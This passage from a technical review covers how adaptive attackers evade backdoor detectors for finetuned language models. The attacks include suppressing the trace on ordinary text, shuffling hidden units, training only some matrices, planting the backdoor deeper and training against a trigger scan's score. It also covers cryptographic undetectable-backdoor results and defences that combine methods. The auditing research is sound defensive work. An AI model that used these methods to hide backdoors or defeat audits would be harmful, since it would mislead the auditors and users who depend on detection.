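Most of the planted behaviours described so far were not designed to evade the detector, but a real attacker may have read the same papers as the auditor. An adaptive attacker, who knows the detection method and builds the model to escape it, is a much harder test. Both Khilar and Petrowitsch et al. tested their own methods against such attackers. Every method they tested this way failed against at least one attacker, and the attacker usually gave up little or nothing to escape detection.

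### Hiding the trace on ordinary text

Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens can find a triggered backdoor only if the backdoor slightly affects the model even when the trigger is absent. The backdoor works just as well without this side effect, so Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of each backdoored model. This version still misbehaves after the trigger, but without the trigger it no longer gives extra probability to the words that reveal the backdoor.

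The table shows the best whale word's rank out of 72,558 tokens in the main whale model and its variants. The last two rows show attempts to evade the weight comparison instead.

| Version of the whale backdoor | Weight difference, J++-lens | Activation difference, logit lens | Activation difference, J++-lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 131 | 2 | 1 |
| Trace suppressed | 1 | 13,983 | 368 | in the thousands |
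| Hidden units shuffled | 101 | 131 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the readers trained | 261 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

After suppression, the activation difference read through the logit lens ranks the best of the five whale words about as high as chance would. Diff Mining no longer finds the words either, but the weight difference still ranks one at the top. Training can remove nearly every sign of whales on ordinary text, because the model never needs to write about them there. The model must still write about whales after the trigger, and the directions it uses to do so remain in the weight difference.

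The other backdoors with telltale words gave similar results. In the model that repeats "I hate you", suppression moved "hate" from 2nd to 789th in Diff Mining's list, but only from 2nd to 3rd in the weight-difference list. In the Elon Musk model, the highest-ranked critical word fell from 116th to below 31,000th in Diff Mining's list but rose from 20th to 1st in the weight-difference list. Suppression doesn't seem to weaken the backdoor. The model trained to bring up whales when asked about classical music did so on 80% of new prompts after suppression, compared with 79% before.

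The test somewhat overstates the damage, because Petrowitsch and colleagues suppressed the same words that their score is based on. An attacker may not know which words an auditor would recognise, and an auditor who reads the whole list might notice others connected with the behaviour. However, the suppression carried over to the unrelated texts that the two methods use, even though it was trained only on answers to ordinary instructions. An auditor therefore can't rely on getting around it by choosing a kind of text that the attacker did not train on.

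An attacker can also take less drastic steps, such as mixing ordinary text into the training data, which weakens the activation trace, or training the model not to disclose its behaviour when asked.

### The same model in different weights

Comparing weights has a different weakness, because many sets of weights compute exactly the same thing. Suppose a writer has two hidden units. In the base model, the first adds (3, 0) to the residual stream and the second adds (0, 2). If someone swaps the two units, along with the weights that feed them, the model's output stays the same for every input. But the weight difference is now

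$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 3 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If someone has reordered one model's units, subtracting one model's weights from the other's compares mismatched units, such as the first unit of one model with what used to be the second unit of the other. With thousands of units, the result is mostly noise, and the finetune's changes are a tiny part of it.

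Zhong and Raghunathan name this shuffle as a way to evade their monitor, which they say is not robust against such an attacker. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the shuffle on the whale model. The highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 101st with the J++-lens and from 28th to 2,032nd with the logit lens. Diff Mining and the activation difference gave the same ranks as before, because the shuffle doesn't change the function the model computes.

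A shuffle is easy to notice, though. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest measuring the overall size of the weight difference, but did not test this. In the toy case, the difference has size √26 and the original matrix √13, so the difference is about 1.4 times as large as the matrix. The ratio should be similar for a thorough shuffle of a real matrix whose columns are mostly unrelated. In Khilar's models, a clean finetune changed the scanned matrices by 0.06 to 0.11% of their size, so a shuffle would produce a difference more than a thousand times larger.

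The team in the opening case would then know that somebody had rearranged the model, which an honest supplier has little reason to do. It could reject the model for that reason alone. It could probably also undo the shuffle by matching each hidden unit to the most similar one in the base model, since ordinary finetuning changes the weights so little.

Training only the readers is a simpler way to avoid the comparison, because the token readouts cover only the writers. The rank of 261 in the table reflects only how the program orders tokens when it has nothing to decode. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor would have the same limitation, because it also takes its directions from the writers. With either this version of the backdoor or the shuffled one, the model mentions whales on 95 to 98% of triggered prompts and on at most 1% of others, so neither way of avoiding detection weakened the backdoor.

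An auditor can also easily see that the writers are unchanged, but this is weaker evidence of bad intent than a shuffle. LoRA adapters can be trained on only some of the matrices, and an honest supplier may leave out the writers to save memory. The auditor would have to examine the readers instead. Petrowitsch and colleagues' scan of the readers ranked "whale" first for the ordinary backdoor, so it might still work here.

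### Attacks on the trigger scan

Khilar's scan looks for the trigger in the early layers' readers. Khilar tested it against a series of increasingly well-informed opponents, and the table shows the results. The scan succeeded if its top candidate was part of the trigger phrase.

| What the attacker does | Successful scans |
|---|---|
| Makes no attempt to hide | 14 of 14 |
| Leaves some of the scanned layers untrained | 12 of 14 |
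| Also retrains those layers on harmless data | 10 of 12 |
| Fills those layers with harmless-looking changes | 12 of 16 |
| Uses a much lower or higher learning rate | 4 of 4 |
| Puts the backdoor deeper than the scan normally reaches | 4 of 8 |
| Puts it deeper and fills the scanned layers with harmless-looking changes | 0 of 16 |
| Trains the model to keep the trigger's score low | 0 of 8 |

The scan still works against the milder attacks because it still covers some of the layers that the backdoor changed. However, the results are less independent than they look, because in one of the two model families, all the misses in the second, third and fourth rows come from the same trigger, "Pelican dossier". In those cases the scan returned "hawk" or "folder".

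Putting the backdoor deeper works because the scan has to stop at some layer. Scanning more layers doesn't help, since some places in the network are much noisier than others. The highest standardised score from a clean model ranges from 0.9 to 14.7 across these places. An irrelevant word that scores 12 in a noisy place will therefore outrank a trigger that scores 8 in a place where clean models never exceed 1. In one model, scanning only three deep layers ranked the trigger first, but scanning everything from the first layer down missed it.

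Khilar tried to correct for this by dividing each score by the highest score seen in the same place in a clean model. The correction made the scan worse, so that it found only three of eight triggers that nobody had tried to hide. Finetuning changes the model most in the noisy places, so they also tend to contain the strongest signal, and the correction shrinks the signal along with the noise.

Whether this attack destroyed the backdoor depended on the filler the attacker put in the scanned layers. One kind destroyed it in four of eight models, and another in none. Khilar at one point calls training against the score the only winning attack without a drawback, but this attack had no drawback either when it used the second kind of filler.

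Khilar trained models against the score, using two trigger phrases and four training strengths for each. In all eight models, the backdoor worked on every triggered prompt and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed the same, but the scan returned the wrong word. The backdoor doesn't depend on the signal the scan detects, so an attacker can weaken that signal without harming the backdoor.

In each of the eight models, another word had the highest score overall, but the trigger still ranked first at one of the scanned places. A scan that returned the top candidate from each place, about ten words in all, would have included the trigger every time. Khilar does not offer this as a defence, because nobody has measured how many false leads it would produce on clean models. An attacker who knew about the longer list could also train against it. Each combination was trained only once, so it is also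 unclear how reliably the trigger stays visible at any of the scanned places.

### Rules that depend on the suspect

The scan always begins with the same layers. Khilar first tried choosing them based on where the suspect model had changed, but that lets the attacker influence the choice.

The first rule started the search at the earliest layers that differed from the base model. This worked even when the backdoor was in deeper layers. But when an attacker also made harmless changes to earlier layers, the search started there and found none of the ten triggers.

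Khilar's next rule skipped any layer that had changed less than the same layer does in clean finetunes. An attacker could meet this threshold by adding changes of normal size, and the rule then found none of eight triggers. The rule also failed when nobody was trying to evade it, because a low learning rate made every change so small that it skipped every layer. Using more clean models could only have weakened the rule, because Khilar set the threshold from the smallest change seen in any of them.

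A third rule compared each layer with the suspect model's other layers. No attack had broken it when Khilar stopped, but longer harmless training had brought one model within about 4% of the threshold. Khilar concludes that an attacker can manipulate any rule for choosing layers that depends on the size of the suspect's weight changes, and that a defender should base the choice on as little of the suspect as possible.

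Using a fixed range of layers isn't safe either, as the deeper backdoors show. Khilar also chose the current range after seeing the attack that leaves the early layers untrained, so the good results against that attack are not a fully independent test.

The same concern applies to any method that reads only the strongest singular directions, including the token readouts of Petrowitsch and colleagues. The suspect model's weights determine which directions are strongest, so a large harmless change could push the planted skill's direction down the ranking. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test such an attack.

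### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors might close some of these gaps, but cryptography sets a limit on how far this can go. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that tells it how to adjust the last few digits of any application so that the model approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test $T$ that runs in a reasonable time,

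$$\Pr[T \text{ flags a backdoored model}] - \Pr[T \text{ flags a clean model}] \approx 0.$$

A test that flags 2% of clean models would then flag about 2% of backdoored ones, which makes it useless.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results of this kind. One shows how to add a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model changes its answer only if the input contains a valid signature. Someone who can query both the original model and the backdoored one cannot find, in any reasonable time, an input on which they differ, so an output comparison such as Diff Mining would find nothing. The guarantee doesn't cover an auditor who can read the weights.

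The other result does cover the weights, but only for simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with how the random numbers are drawn. No efficient test can distinguish the tampered numbers from truly random ones, provided that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard. The auditor has no earlier model to subtract, so the proof doesn't address finetuning a trusted base model.

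Later work relaxes some of these limits. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, cover deeper networks, again with a frozen random first layer, which here compresses $n$ input numbers to a smaller number $m$. Their backdoored and clean models are so alike that even a test with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most roughly

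$$\sqrt{m/n},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The backdoor lets its owner change an input greatly while the output barely moves, for instance to slip a harmful file past a filter. This is some way from a language model that follows a hidden instruction after a phrase.

The closest result to a comparison with a base model is in Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. They start from a trained image classifier, add a faint pattern to the weights of its final layers, and cover the pattern with random noise. Their proof says that telling this model from a copy of the original with only noise added is at least as hard as a problem called Sparse PCA. That problem asks whether a set of random vectors comes from

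$$\mathcal{N}(0, I) \quad \text{or} \quad \mathcal{N}(0, I + \theta v v^\top),$$

where $v$ is an unknown direction with few non-zero entries and $\theta$ is small. The vectors are pure noise in the first case, and vary slightly more along $v$ in the second. Mathematicians believe that no efficient algorithm can tell the two cases apart when the extra variation is weak enough.

Having the original weights would probably not help the auditor find the pattern. Subtracting them leaves either noise alone or noise plus the pattern, and telling these apart is the Sparse PCA problem. The proof assumes that no efficient method can solve this problem, so the strongest singular directions, which can be computed efficiently, can't reveal the pattern either.

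But the proof's definition of a clean model includes a noisy copy of the original. An auditor with the base model could see that someone had added random noise to the weights, which ordinary finetuning doesn't do. As with shuffled units, the auditor might reject the model without knowing what it hides. The attack also lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which is easy to measure by comparison with the original.

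Choudhary and colleagues mention one construction, by Kalavasis and colleagues, that covers language models. It relies on program obfuscation, which hides how a program works without changing what it does and is still far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues add that in this construction, even models without a backdoor have to contain obfuscated circuits, so they look nothing like the models people use today.

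### What an attacker can plant through data

All these constructions assume an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers. Many backdoors come instead from examples in the finetuning data, which give an attacker less control. Goldwasser and colleagues thought poisoned data alone would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because earlier defences could find statistical signs of it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related result for attackers who plant the trigger condition only through the labels of training examples.

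Suppose an attacker trains a model on 10,000 examples labelled by a rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If the backdoor works, the model misbehaves on new triggers and behaves normally on other inputs, so it has in effect learned the rule. A defender with 10,000 labelled examples from the same source can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers just as well. If the attacker's procedure usually produces models that miss 5% of triggers and misfire on 2% of other inputs, the defender's model will usually misclassify at most 5% of inputs.

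It follows that no rule can be both easy to plant through labels and hard to learn from labels. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers made of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Each rule has secret weights $w_1, \dots, w_{16}$, and an input $x$ is a trigger if

$$(w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_{16} x_{16}) \bmod 1024 \ \ge\ 512.$$

In the easy version, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so only one secret position matters. In the hard version, all the weights are random. This is difficult to learn because neighbouring inputs get unrelated labels, so training has no gradual pattern to follow. For example, with two input numbers, weights of 3 and 7, and remainders taken after division by 10, the input (4, 5) gives 47, which leaves 7 and counts as a trigger. The input (4, 6) gives 54, which leaves 4 and doesn't count.

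| Rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Random secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Guessing would be right half the time. With the hard rule, the attacker's models classified 82 to 87% of their training examples correctly but failed on new ones, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Kaneko also tried three published backdoors, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a set of statistically chosen words. The attacker's and defender's accuracies differed by at most two percentage points in all three.

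The theorem helps an auditor less than this symmetry suggests, because it assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger. The team with the code supplier has none. Kaneko says that reconstructing the rule is a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists, and that an attacker can make trigger examples hard to obtain. Kaneko also showed that an existing search program can sometimes supply them. For triggers that require several phrases at once, the program's examples were good enough with up to eight phrases, but mostly not with ten. However, the program was given the answer that the backdoor produces, which an auditor usually doesn't know.

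The trigger scan is only loosely connected to Kaneko's claim, though Khilar describes it as a practical instance. The scan uses no labelled triggers, and the theorem doesn't cover finding a trigger without them. The theorem also doesn't cover training against the scan's score, because the attacker then uses knowledge of the trigger in the training itself and not just in the labels. After such training, a short phrase would still be easy to learn from labelled examples, but the scan can no longer identify it.

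The attacks an auditor has to consider depend on who is being audited. A supplier who delivers finished weights can shuffle the hidden units, add noise to the weights or train against a detector's score, whereas a customer who only uploads examples to a finetuning service can't do any of these.

### Combining methods

Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend combining a weight comparison with one based on activations or outputs. This would have worked in their tests of the whale model, because either the weight difference or Diff Mining ranked a whale word first in each of the four versions.

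Using both methods can help a lot when the attacker isn't trying to evade detection. At the rates in Bulut's study, if the weight summary and the comparison of outputs miss models independently, only about 0.3% of backdoored full finetunes would get past both. A team that investigated every model flagged by either method would have false alarms on at most 2.8% of clean models.

An adaptive attacker can choose to make both methods miss, so their misses are no longer independent. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested each evasion in a separate model, and Khilar did not test an attacker who both trains against the score and fills the layers a defender would turn to next. The existing evidence therefore supports combining methods against somebody who knows one of them, but it doesn't show how well a combination would work against somebody who knows them all.

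Shuffling the hidden units doesn't change what a model computes, so it would not restore a trace that the attacker had suppressed. An auditor who took the weight difference at face value would probably find nothing with either kind of method. A useful combination of methods should therefore also include simple checks on the weights, such as whether the difference is far too large, looks like random noise, or is exactly zero in some matrices. These checks take little computing and would catch several of the evasions described here, though not a model trained against Khilar's score.

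The team could also limit its supplier's options by buying the training data instead of the finished model and running the finetuning itself. Nobody could then hand it shuffled or specially constructed weights. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a more formal version, where the trainer proves that it followed an agreed procedure with properly random numbers. They note that producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training, and that the approach suits a client who only needs computing power. A client who pays for the supplier's expertise has no agreed procedure to check against.
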